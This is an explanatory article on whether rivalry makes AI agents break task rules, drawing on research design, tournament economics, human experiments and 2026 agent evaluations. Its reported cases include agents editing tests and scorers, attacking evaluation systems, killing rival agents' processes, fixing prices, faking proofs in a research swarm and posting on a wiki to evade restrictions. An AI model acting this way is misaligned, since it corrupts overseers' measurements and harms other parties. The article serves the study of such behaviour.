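# Competition between AI agents and rule-breaking tool use

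## What counts as competition and what counts as rule-breaking

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Agents sometimes break the rules of their tasks, for example by editing the file that scores them, looking up an answer they should work out, or shutting down another agent's program. Researchers have recorded this both in agents that work alone and in agents that compete with others at games, selling or building things. It is hard to tell whether having a rival makes agents break rules more often, because a task with a rival usually differs from a task without one in several other ways too.

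### Agents, harnesses and sandboxes

A language model only produces text. A program called the harness turns that text into action. It gives the model a prompt and a list of tools, carries out the tool calls the model writes (such as a command to run or a page to open), and adds the results to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model stops or runs out of turns. Anyone who tests "an agent" is therefore testing a model and a harness together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out. Most tests take place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that the agent is not allowed to leave. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), for instance, the agent can read files in the sandbox, run shell commands and Python, and write files that the harness then reads and scores. The tools an agent uses for its task can often also reach the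 system that scores its work.

Board games are a simple example. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) gives agents endgames in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. At each step the agent types one command, and the harness runs it and returns the terminal output. Some commands try out a line of play without changing the real game, another forfeits, and the turn ends when the agent commits a move. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) gives agents more freedom in its chess games. The agent has a full command line, Python, a folder it can write to and up to 64 model calls per game. Stockfish, a free chess program much stronger than any human player, replies to each move the agent submits. The prompt lets the agent write its own temporary tools, so an agent that codes a small search program to pick its moves is competing within the rules, but one that found the file holding the position and removed its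 opponent's queen would be breaking them.

### Four competitive settings

A setting is competitive when one party's success lowers another's. The simplest case is a two-sided match with one winner. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests with planted opportunities to cheat, includes chess and Go games that the agent plays from a favorable position against "another model".

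In a ranking, each competitor does the same task alone, and a table compares the scores. One *CheatBench* task is a drawing competition against other AIs, with a live leaderboard. The five opponents are invented, and every valid entry stays in sixth place regardless of quality. The competition consists of a few sentences in the prompt and a fake leaderboard, but this is enough for an experiment because an agent can respond only to what it reads.

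A shared market differs from a match that only one side can win, because sellers competing for the same customers can all gain by competing less. They are therefore often tempted to make deals with their rivals, which would be pointless in such a match. In a pricing game from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents bought at identical wholesale prices and each tried to maximize its own profit. Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run rival vending machines, is a longer simulation of the same sort.

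Finally, agents on a shared machine can have incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same Python program on a shared server, each in a different language. Each could finish only by undoing the others' work, although there was no prize or scoreboard and none of them knew about the others at first.

### Four classes of conduct

*Environment tampering* means changing the files, programs or scorer that define the task instead of doing the task. *RH-Detect* (2026), which brings together eleven datasets of such behavior, includes an agent that was given an arithmetic puzzle and replaced the function that checks its answer with one that always reports a pass.

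Many violations don't change the environment. For example, an agent may search the web for a published solution, read an answer key, or ask a chess engine for moves in a test of its own play. These are *out-of-bounds actions*, tool uses that the task's rules or access limits exclude. Tampering is usually out of bounds too, but it needs a separate name because it corrupts the record of who won. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers both in its definition of cheating, which is any action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. AISI applies the label without implying an intent to deceive.

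*Sabotage* is tool use that damages a rival's work or access. It has no exact equivalent when an agent works alone, because it requires a rival or at least someone else's property. In Anthropic's shared-server experiment, the agents disabled one another's user accounts, ran scripts that searched for and killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

*Misconduct within the rules of the simulation* involves no forbidden tool use. In the pricing game, agents with a private channel had agreed on explicit price floors by the third round, using only the messaging and pricing actions that the software offered. Their conduct is objectionable because competing firms may not agree on prices in the world that the simulation imitates. Lying to a simulated supplier and breaking a promise to a simulated partner also belong in this class. Much of the evidence that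 competition worsens behavior is of this kind, but price fixing in a game is little evidence of whether an agent would edit the game's files.

Bluffing in a bluffing game belongs to none of the four. The rules of poker allow a player to represent a strong hand, and the other players expect it. The bluff changes no files, bypasses no access limits, and violates no outside standard, since the real game permits it too. The same goes for a player in a hidden-role game who denies being the villain. If the agent opened the file that stores the other players' cards, that would be an out-of-bounds action, and lying afterwards to cover it up would be a different kind of deception from bluffing. *RH-Detect* includes a case like this from the word game Wordle, in which an agent reads the answer from a file and then invents a plausible series of guesses, which deceives the person who set the task.

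Researchers define rule-breaking differently. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), editing a test file counts as a violation even if the agent's answer is right, but reading the file does not. Phan and colleagues count reading the first few bytes of a planted proof as a violation. Studies also treat failed attempts differently. *FrogNano* (2026) records separately whether an agent attempted a violation and whether the attempt could have changed its reward. AISI counts attempts. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a review of test logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, report only runs in which cheating produced a successful solution. Their rates range from 0.1% to 4.8% depending on the benchmark. Because of these differences, subtracting one study's rate from another's does not measure the effect of competition.

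### The comparison that would answer the question

The quantity of interest is a difference between two rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{violation} \mid \text{rival}) - P(\text{violation} \mid \text{no rival})$$

The effect of competition is the rate of violations against a rival minus the rate when the agent works alone, which is the solo baseline. The model, harness, task, tools and definition of a violation must be the same in both conditions. If an agent tampers in 12% of runs against a rival and in 9% of otherwise identical solo runs, competition accounts for three of the 12 percentage points.

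A difference in percentage points can mislead when rates are low. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) note that a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, though the first is a far bigger change in behavior. They prefer to compare odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The first rise multiplies the odds by about five and the second by less than 1.2. The difference in points is still the useful number for a company that wants to know how many extra incidents to expect, so it makes sense to look at both.

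The same AISI work is a good example of what "all else equal" requires. Järviniemi and colleagues built eleven simulated workplaces in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message. They varied twelve features independently, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal clashed with what the humans wanted, and whether someone planned to replace the model. With 628,653 samples from 23 models, they could estimate the effect of each feature separately, but the twelve did not include the presence of a rival.

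Adding or removing a rival in such a design is easy in some settings and awkward in others. A researcher can turn a ranking into a solo task by deleting the leaderboard and the sentences about opponents. This is harder with chess because a match needs an opponent, and the nearest solo versions (describing the same engine as a practice partner, or giving the agent a set of positions to solve) change more than the rivalry.

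### What else changes when a rival appears

Whether an agent can complete the task by legitimate means at its level of skill probably matters most. A strong opponent can make that impossible, and so can a mistake in the set-up. AISI once gave a model a hacking exercise that was accidentally misconfigured and had no solution. The model had no rival to beat, but it went as far as running code on an external service on the open internet to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. In a *CheatBench* "jigsaw tournament", agents must count puzzle pieces by eye, without code, but the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a planted number. Six of the nine main agents cheated in every run. It would be rash to attribute this to the tournament framing, because the task could not be won legitimately.

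Competitive and solo tasks can also differ in the opportunities they give an agent to break rules. A match may run from a file that the agent can edit, or leave a chess engine accessible, while the solo task used for comparison keeps its scorer inaccessible. The harness also affects these opportunities. When Phan and colleagues moved the model Muse Spark 1.3 from its maker's harness to a general-purpose one, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

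The wording of the goal can also change a model's behavior. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompts cut the average score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra across their ten categories from 47.4% to 2.8%, though Gemini 3.8 Flash only fell from 74.9% to 58.9%. Changing one sentence in a chess prompt, from beating the best chess algorithms to showing chess ability "with other players", lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 90% to 15%, even though the opponent was Stockfish both times. That 75-point drop is larger than most effects that anyone would expect from the rival itself. Researchers who add a competitor tend to add "win at all costs" or something like it in the same edit, so the effect of the competitor can't be separated from the effect of the wording.

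Prompts that introduce a rival often also include a threat, for example that the loser will be shut down or replaced. Järviniemi and colleagues varied threats to the model separately and found their effects less consistent than those of stated goals and goal conflicts. If a study introduces a rival and a shutdown threat together, its results cannot show which one caused any rule-breaking.

The number of attempts is the easiest of these to overlook. If an agent has a chance $p$ of breaking a rule at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in $k$ steps is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 1%, the agent would break a rule in 4.9% of five-step solo tasks and 33% of forty-move matches. The match has a higher violation rate only because it has more steps.

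A difference in difficulty can look like an effect of competition. Suppose an agent cheats in 30% of runs when it cannot succeed honestly and in 2% when it can, whether or not it has a rival. A researcher tests it in 1,000 matches against a strong opponent and on 1,000 fairly easy solo tasks.

| | Unwinnable runs | Winnable runs | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 900 | 100 | 270 + 2 = 272 | 27.2% |
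| Solo task | 100 | 900 | 30 + 18 = 48 | 4.8% |

The researcher finds a gap of 22.4 points, all of it due to difficulty. The gap would disappear if unwinnable matches were compared with unwinnable solo tasks, and winnable matches with winnable solo tasks. Comparing an easy match with a hard solo task can cause the opposite error, hiding a real effect of competition.

The way researchers build a test can make competition appear to cause rule-breaking even when it doesn't. Violations were so rare in the first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues' workplaces that they had to adjust the scenarios until some appeared. If a researcher adjusted a competitive scenario this way until the agent cheated, and then removed the rival, the rate of cheating would probably fall. But almost any change would have lowered it, because the researcher tuned every detail with the rival present. Järviniemi and colleagues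 call this circular analysis. To avoid it, they tuned on randomly chosen combinations of features, so that the tuning didn't favor any single version.

### How many runs it takes

Even a clean comparison needs a lot of data when violations are uncommon. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that evaluations are experiments and that their designers should plan them as such. Take a solo baseline of 5% and a rate of 10% with a rival, so that competition doubles the violations. The usual standards are a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). The standard formula for the number of runs in each arm is

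$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.05$, $p_2 = 0.10$ and their average $\bar p = 0.075$, the numerator is about 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025. Dividing and rounding up gives 435 runs with the rival and 435 without.

Many experiments on agents use far fewer runs. With 100 runs per arm, the same test would detect this doubling from 5% to 10% only about one time in four. The measured gap would have to reach roughly seven points to count as significant, so every study that detected the true five-point gap would overstate it. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warned language researchers about this exaggeration. Twenty runs per arm can reveal a drop from 90% to 15%, but zero violations in twenty runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. The usual error bars don't help much at that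 size either, because they rest on an approximation that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against below a few hundred data points. Rarer conduct requires many more runs. Hamin and Edelman found grader gaming, in which the agent exploits the automated scorer, in 0.2% of runs on one coding benchmark, and distinguishing that rate from 0.4% would take about 11,700 runs per arm.

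These figures hold only if the runs are independent. Repeating one chess position 435 times gives little evidence about the agent's conduct in other tasks, so the runs should cover many tasks. Giving the agent each task twice, once with the rival and once without, and analyzing the difference for each task also removes most of the effect of variation between tasks. Anthropic recommends this kind of paired analysis for comparing two models.

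## What economic theory and human contests lead us to expect

Economists studied how rivalry affects misconduct decades before anyone could test it on AI agents. Their theory gives a firm reason to expect sabotage when a rival appears, but a much weaker reason to expect more tampering with one's own score.

### The rank-order tournament

A rank-order tournament pays people according to where they place, regardless of the margin. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) used this model to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, even though the person's skills don't triple that day. They argue that the president's salary is a prize that makes everyone lower down work harder.

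In the simplest case there are two workers, $j$ and $k$. Each chooses a level of effort $\mu$, and output is effort plus luck, $q = \mu + \varepsilon$. The worker with the higher output receives $W_1$ and the other receives $W_2$. Worker $j$ wins if $\mu_j - \mu_k$ is greater than $\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_j$, meaning that $j$'s lead in effort outweighs any advantage $k$ has in luck. Call the distribution of that difference in luck $G$, so that $j$ wins with probability $G(\mu_j - \mu_k)$. A little more effort raises this probability at the rate $g(\mu_j - \mu_k)$, where $g$ is the density of $G$. A worker who wants the most money after subtracting the cost of effort, $C(\mu)$, keeps adding effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

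$$C'(\mu_j) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(\mu_j - \mu_k)$$

Two identical workers choose the same effort, so the right-hand side becomes $(W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$, where $W_1 - W_2$ is the prize spread. $g(0)$, the density of luck at a tie, measures how often the contest is close enough for slightly more effort to change the winner. In a contest that is mostly luck, $g(0)$ is small and people try less hard.

### Adding sabotage

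Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that a firm which pays by relative performance can reduce uncooperative behavior by compressing its salaries. The reasoning takes one more step of algebra. Suppose $j$ can take $s_j$ points off $k$'s output at a cost of $c(s_j)$, and $k$ can do the same to $j$. Before luck, $j$'s lead is now $(\mu_j - s_k) - (\mu_k - s_j)$. A point taken from the rival is worth exactly as much as a point of one's own, so between identical workers

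$$c'(s) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

The marginal cost of sabotage equals the prize spread times the density of luck at a tie.

For example, suppose the spread is 100 and the difference in luck is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10, so its density is 1/20. If sabotage costs $s^2/2$, its marginal cost is $s$, and each player chooses $s = 100 \times 1/20 = 5$. Halving the spread to 50 or doubling the range of luck would halve $s$ to 2.5.

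Neither player benefits from the sabotage. Each loses five points of output, pays 12.5 for it and still wins half the time. But a player who refrained while the other sabotaged would win only a quarter of the time, giving up 25 in expected prize money to save 12.5.

In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of this literature, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) count the risk of punishment and the trouble of hiding the act among the downsides of sabotage. They also explain that with three or more contestants, a saboteur would usually target the strongest rival, because holding back someone who was going to lose anyway gains nothing. If luck follows a bell curve, near ties are most likely between evenly matched rivals, so a small act of sabotage is most likely to change the result there. British horse racing data fit this. Brown and Chowdhury, whose work the survey covers, found more interference between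 jockeys in handicap races, which make horses more evenly matched by giving the better ones more weight to carry.

### Why tampering is different

Sabotage requires a victim, but someone who works alone can still inflate their own score. Whether a rival makes this more tempting depends on what the person earned before the rival arrived. Suppose inflating the score by $t$ points costs $t^2/2$, the same as sabotage in the example above. A person who works alone for a fixed payment per point inflates the score until the marginal cost, $t$, equals that payment.

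| Set-up | Gain from one more point | Sabotage | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, prize spread 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rival, prize spread 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Alone, paid 3 per point | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Alone, paid 8 per point | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Sabotage rises from zero in every comparison between working alone and facing a rival. Score inflation can rise or fall. For example, a worker who moves from being paid 8 per point to a tournament with a spread of 100 between the winner's and loser's prizes has less reason to inflate the score.

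The same is true if the solo task has a pass mark. Lazear and Rosen observe that trying to beat a fixed standard creates the same incentives as trying to beat another player. If the prizes are equal and luck is normally distributed, a pass mark set at a worker's expected score actually gives an incentive about 1.4 times as strong as an equally good rival does, because the rival's luck adds noise to the result.

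These formulas describe misconduct in small amounts, but an agent that can edit the file holding a chess position can win the game with one edit. If the edit has a fixed cost $F$ and the agent would win honestly with probability $P$, the agent gains by cheating when $(W_1 - W_2)(1 - P) > F$. If the prizes differ by 100 and the edit costs 60, only agents with less than a 40% chance of winning honestly would cheat. A strong opponent and a hard exam both lower $P$, and the incentive to cheat is the same in both. This is a theoretical reason to compare matches with solo tasks that are equally hard to complete honestly.

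### What people do in contests

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) tested the prize-spread formula on 336 students in Germany. One student in each group of four acted as employer and set the total pay and the spread between winner and losers. The other three chose levels of effort and, in most versions, sabotage. Sabotage rose by 0.041 points per unit of spread, about half the 0.083 that the theory implies. In the main version, it averaged 11.0 points with unequal prizes and 5.7 points when everyone received the same pay, even though sabotage could then only lose a player money.

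Some field evidence comes from the Spanish football league, which widened the prize spread by raising the reward for a win from two points to three. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams then fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls.

People also sabotage for rank alone. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, paid 585 students a flat wage to decode numbers into letters over ten rounds, in groups of three. In most versions, the students saw how they ranked in their group after each round. Seeing the ranking raised average output from 23 correct answers to 29. Some students could spend part of their wage to lower a group member's score, and others to raise their own, though neither earned them money. About 35% of the students given each option used it at least once. When the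 software gave the top student a gold medal and the bottom one a donkey hat, these figures rose to 51% for sabotage and 41% for inflating one's own score. The saboteurs tended to target whoever ranked just above them.

The experiment shows that a ranking can take the place of a cash prize. Charness and colleagues never gave students who saw no ranking the option to inflate their scores, so the experiment can't show how much the ranking increased inflation. No one in these two laboratory experiments broke a rule, because sabotage was an option on the screen.

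*Does competition enhance performance or cheating?* (Schwieren and Weichselbaumer, 2007) comes closer to the comparison that matters for AI agents. In the experiment, 65 students in Barcelona solved computer mazes for 30 minutes and wrote down how many they had finished. The instructions forbade the game's built-in shortcuts, such as a button that solved the maze automatically. Half of the students earned 30 cents per maze. The others competed in groups of six, in which the winner earned €1.80 per maze and everyone else got only the fee for showing up. A hidden program recorded the screen at every click to reveal who used a shortcut or overstated their total.

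37.5% of students cheated without competition and 42.4% cheated with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is so small that the data fit anything from a fall of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about 29. Among students who solved fewer mazes than the median, 4 of 14 (28.6%) cheated without competition and 10 of 17 (58.8%) cheated with it. Among the better players, cheating fell from 44.4% to 25%, though that change could easily be due to chance.

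Weak players would plausibly cheat more in a winner-take-all contest, since they have little chance of winning honestly, but I would not rely heavily on the result.

The evidence among weak players is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer also measured ability by the number of mazes a student solved in the same session, and a student who plans to overstate that number has less reason to keep solving.

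A much larger project found only a small effect. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior, and ran all of them with 18,123 people in total. Of these designs, 23 measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity. On average, competition worsened behavior by 0.086 standard deviations. If behavior follows a bell curve, a random person from the control group would behave better than a random competitor about 52 times in 100.

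Results varied across the designs far more than chance would explain. Four showed a clear harmful effect and one showed a clear improvement. Huber and colleagues estimate that a single new design of this kind could plausibly show anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 standard deviations to a beneficial one of 0.31. One experiment is therefore weak evidence about competition in general, even with a large sample. In some designs, the stakes also differed between conditions. In one, everyone earned 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving, but competitors got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent, so any extra cheating could have come from the money as easily as from the rivalry.

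### What plays the part of the prize for a language model

A language model gets no salary or medal, so the theory applies to it only if something else has the same effect as the prize spread. At least three things could have that effect, and they lead to different predictions.

The simplest candidate for an AI agent's prize is the goal in its prompt. An agent told to win may act as though winning were worth something, and stronger wording may work like a larger gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. This would fit the chess result of Phan and colleagues, in which rewording the goal sharply reduced cheating. It would also explain why the agents on Anthropic's shared server attacked one another without any prize. On this view, a rival matters when it stands in the way of the goal, just as any other obstacle would.

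Instructions can also affect the deterrents to sabotage. Killing a competing process takes an agent one command, so the main deterrent may be the conflict with its instructions and with what its developers trained it to avoid. Phan and colleagues' "Don't cheat!" would then work by strengthening that deterrent. Harbring and Irlenbusch tried something similar on people. The main version of their game only asked for "number B", while another version described a workplace and called sabotage by its name. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 in the main version to 7.1 in the other. Most of the drop came when pay was equal. With unequal prizes, sabotage fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could be chance.

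Another candidate is reward in past training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. The resulting habits remain when people later use the model, even though it no longer receives the reward. A model that earned high scores by fooling automatic tests might tamper with a scorer whether or not it has a rival. It would have had little chance to learn sabotage unless its training included opponents, as when researchers train models to win over an audience. Tampering would then be common in both conditions and sabotage rare, the reverse of what tournament theory predicts.

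Finally, a model may imitate people. Its training text includes many accounts of athletes doping and colleagues undermining each other, and a prompt that mentions a rival may elicit similar behavior, even if the rival has no effect on the agent's task. A researcher could test this by telling an agent to score as high as it can and adding a leaderboard in half of the runs. The leaderboard changes neither the goal nor the means of reaching it, so an agent that only pursues its stated goal has no new reason to cheat. But an agent that imitates people might behave like the French students, who paid to move up a ranking that earned them nothing.

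None of these substitutes can be measured in units. An experimenter can halve a cash prize and check whether sabotage halves, but nobody knows which wording would halve a language model's incentive to win. For AI agents, the theory can therefore predict at most the direction of an effect, and researchers have to measure its size in experiments.

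## How often agents break rules when they have no rival

Agents with no rival break rules in anywhere from under 1% to more than half of runs, depending on the model, the wording of the task and whether the researchers picked tasks that tempt agents to cheat. No single figure can therefore serve as the solo baseline.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

In 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 had cheated on research tasks, in one case by altering a time function to trick the scorer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) then made cheating easy to count. Coding benchmarks usually check an agent's program with unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Zhong and colleagues changed some of these tests to contradict the written instructions. One altered test demands that a function for recognizing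 prime numbers reject the number 7. An agent that follows the instructions fails such a test, so any agent that passes has cheated.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the impossible tasks in one set of repairs to large software projects, but only 2.9% in a set of short programming exercises. Agents had more tools in the repair tasks, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the prompt forbade. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected output, or that redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

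Hiding the tests from the agents cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. On another set of repairs, letting an agent stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Many of these agents apparently cheated because the harness gave them no other way to finish, and most games also offer no alternative except resigning.

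### Rates in 2026

Cheating has since become common enough to distort measurements of skill. METR (2026) estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how many hours of human work a task can require before the model's success rate falls to 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

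All five models AISI examined tried to cheat on hacking exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cases. It found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it cheated. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

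OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor on several kinds of solo work. The first three rows below show results at the highest reasoning effort.

| Test | What counts as a violation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard hacking exercises with a planted shortcut | Attacking the evaluation system around the exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Professional tasks that run into a barrier, such as denied access | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
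| Office tasks in which a second model has just blocked a command | Retrying the command or evading the block | 5% | 0% |
| Computer and browser work with ambiguous instructions | Unintended outcomes such as unauthorized purchases | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| 54,218 past coding jobs at OpenAI, replayed in simulation | Conduct that a user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the first row is about 400 times its rate in the last. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, and part from the replay, which repeats only the final stage of each job. OpenAI also chose the hacking exercises because they were the hardest in its collection, and some may have been impossible. The last row is a better guide to everyday coding, at least inside OpenAI. Among the replayed jobs, 73 produced a serious flag for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra.

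The apparently large improvement from one model to the next doesn't carry over to every test. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted shortcut in OpenAI's test, but it cheated nearly half the time in *CheatBench*, by Phan and colleagues. OpenAI's shortcut requires a deliberate attack on a system outside the task, whereas many of the shortcuts in *CheatBench* are as simple as reading a file that the agent should have left alone. Training a model to avoid break-ins may do little to prevent such minor violations.

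GPT-6 Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, tested a near-final version for OpenAI and found that it expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort. Automated flags, on the other hand, can overstate cheating. Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, ran GPT-6 Astra on real coding tasks and found 16 suspected cases of cheating, all of which proved innocent on review.

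The worst violations have changed since 2025, when agents in *ImpossibleBench* edited tests or wrote code to fool them, all within a small project folder. In 2026, agents attacked the systems that ran their evaluations, and some attacked companies unrelated to the task.

### The effect of telling an agent not to cheat

A short prohibition can prevent nearly all rule-breaking or hardly any of it. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the agent acted outside the exercise's limits in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by inserting malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Other language models simulated all the tools, so these attacks harmed no one, and the agent may sometimes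 have realized it was in a simulation.

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on their short exercises. All four included an instruction in capitals not to modify the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated in more than 85% of runs with the two loosest. The strictest prompt also instructed the agent to stop and explain the fault if it found a faulty test, and not to shape its code to pass. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated in 33% of runs. On the larger repair tasks, similar wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

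The loose prompts prohibited only one method of cheating, so an agent could obey them and still cheat another way. The strict prompt prohibited the aim as well as the method, and gave the agent something else to do. This does not explain why the strict prompt had so little effect in the larger projects. An instruction may lose influence over a long job, but Zhong and colleagues did not test this.

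OpenAI's models also cause fewer unintended outcomes when the prompt includes a policy on which actions need the user's approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes in computer and browser work fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

The wording also affects how easily a study could detect an effect of competition. Suppose a rival doubles the rate of violations. By the standard formula, detecting the doubling takes about 160 runs in each arm if the solo rate is 12%, as in AISI's vaguer version, and about 5,900 if it is 0.4%. A researcher who clearly forbids cheating and finds no difference in a few hundred runs could therefore have missed even a doubling.

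### One hundred agents and a flawed grader

In a Google DeepMind experiment, agents ignored a clear prohibition after they saw others break it without penalty (Paglieri et al., 2026, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*). The researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to study cheating.

The researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The statements ranged from easy exercises to unproved conjectures. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core prompt, according to the technology site tbreak, and differed only in a randomly assigned mathematical specialty. The prompt described them as peers at a scientific conference and asked them to collaborate. It also warned that the system would detect any attempt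 to bypass verification and give the submission "zero credit".

The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system automatically added every proof the grader accepted. The grader checked only that the file compiled, that the text of the theorem had not changed and that a few forbidden commands did not appear. It did not check whether the symbols in the theorem still had their usual meaning.

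In the first 57 minutes, the agents honestly solved 37 problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* recounts that an agent called prover-theta then ran into a bug in the grader. It worked around the bug, then noticed that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The fake proofs appeared in the library, and other agents copied the method from there. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

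Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents by their response. Nine percent used the exploit without hesitating, and 5% refused at first and then gave in. Another 24% refused to cheat and protested. The other 62% never noticed it and kept working on real proofs until no problems were left. The overall rate of 14% therefore understates how tempting the exploit was. Of the 38 agents that knew about it, 14 (37%) used it.

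The experiment falls between cooperation and competition. The agents were instructed to work together, but each problem closed permanently once any agent had an accepted proof, so in practice they were competing for the problems that remained. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes the researchers' description of honest agents wasting computing time while cheating peers "swept the leaderboard".

This race seems to have influenced the agents that changed their minds. One, prover-nu, tried to keep up "with math alone" and gave in after cheats repeatedly closed the problems it was working on. Another, prover-zeta, recorded an ethical dilemma, then wrote: "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" Economic theory would predict this, because each fake proof lowered an honest agent's chance of getting any credit. But prover-mu gave a different reason, one that an agent could have without any race.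 It had seen the grader accept fake proofs and concluded that the threat in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff".

Even if rivalry explains why all the converts cheated, they were only 5 of the 14 agents that did. The first agent to cheat did so when it was stuck. The race may also have influenced the nine that cheated readily, since every agent worked under the first-come rule from the start. To measure the effect of that rule, a researcher would have to run the same group on problems that stay open after the first proof. It would also help to use only problems that the agents can solve, because the 34 left after the first hour were probably the hardest, and some may have been too hard for all of them.

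The run had 100 agents, but they all read the same library and one discovery set off everything that followed, so statistically the run is closer to one observation than to a hundred. But Paglieri and colleagues saw the same split between cheats, converts and protesters in other independent runs, which makes a fluke unlikely.

More agents protested the cheating than cheated, although nobody had asked them to police one another. An agent called prover-beta examined the fake proofs, warned three other agents privately and stopped working until someone restored the rules. Prover-rho reproduced the exploit but declined to submit it, then posted a public warning that "This conference is a sham!" and quit. Several agents sent the organizers complaints or suggestions for a better grader, but no one was reading the complaints during the run. The agents could not remove a fake proof or penalize whoever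 submitted it.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that treating the episode as a software fault and fixing the grader leads to an endless chase in which the exploiters are faster. They say groups of agents need ways to dispute claims and apply graduated penalties. They also oppose cutting off communication, since the library that spread the exploit also let honest agents discover it. Their results support the point about detection, but it remains untested whether penalties would have stopped the cheats, because the agents had none to apply.

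### Agents that cooperated to cheat

In three incidents in 2026, agents broke rules when they weren't competing, and in all three some of them helped others do the same.

The first involved OpenAI agents that had to look up information on the web within a time limit. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the agents discovered in May that they could post on an obscure German programming wiki. Outside researchers later found some 18,000 posts, in which agents asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, activity stopped on June 22, apart from a brief flurry in early July. He suggests that the agents cooperated because of the time limit, leaving one another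 answers so that they could finish in time. The deadline put pressure on the agents but did not make them rivals, because one agent's success did not make it harder for another to finish.

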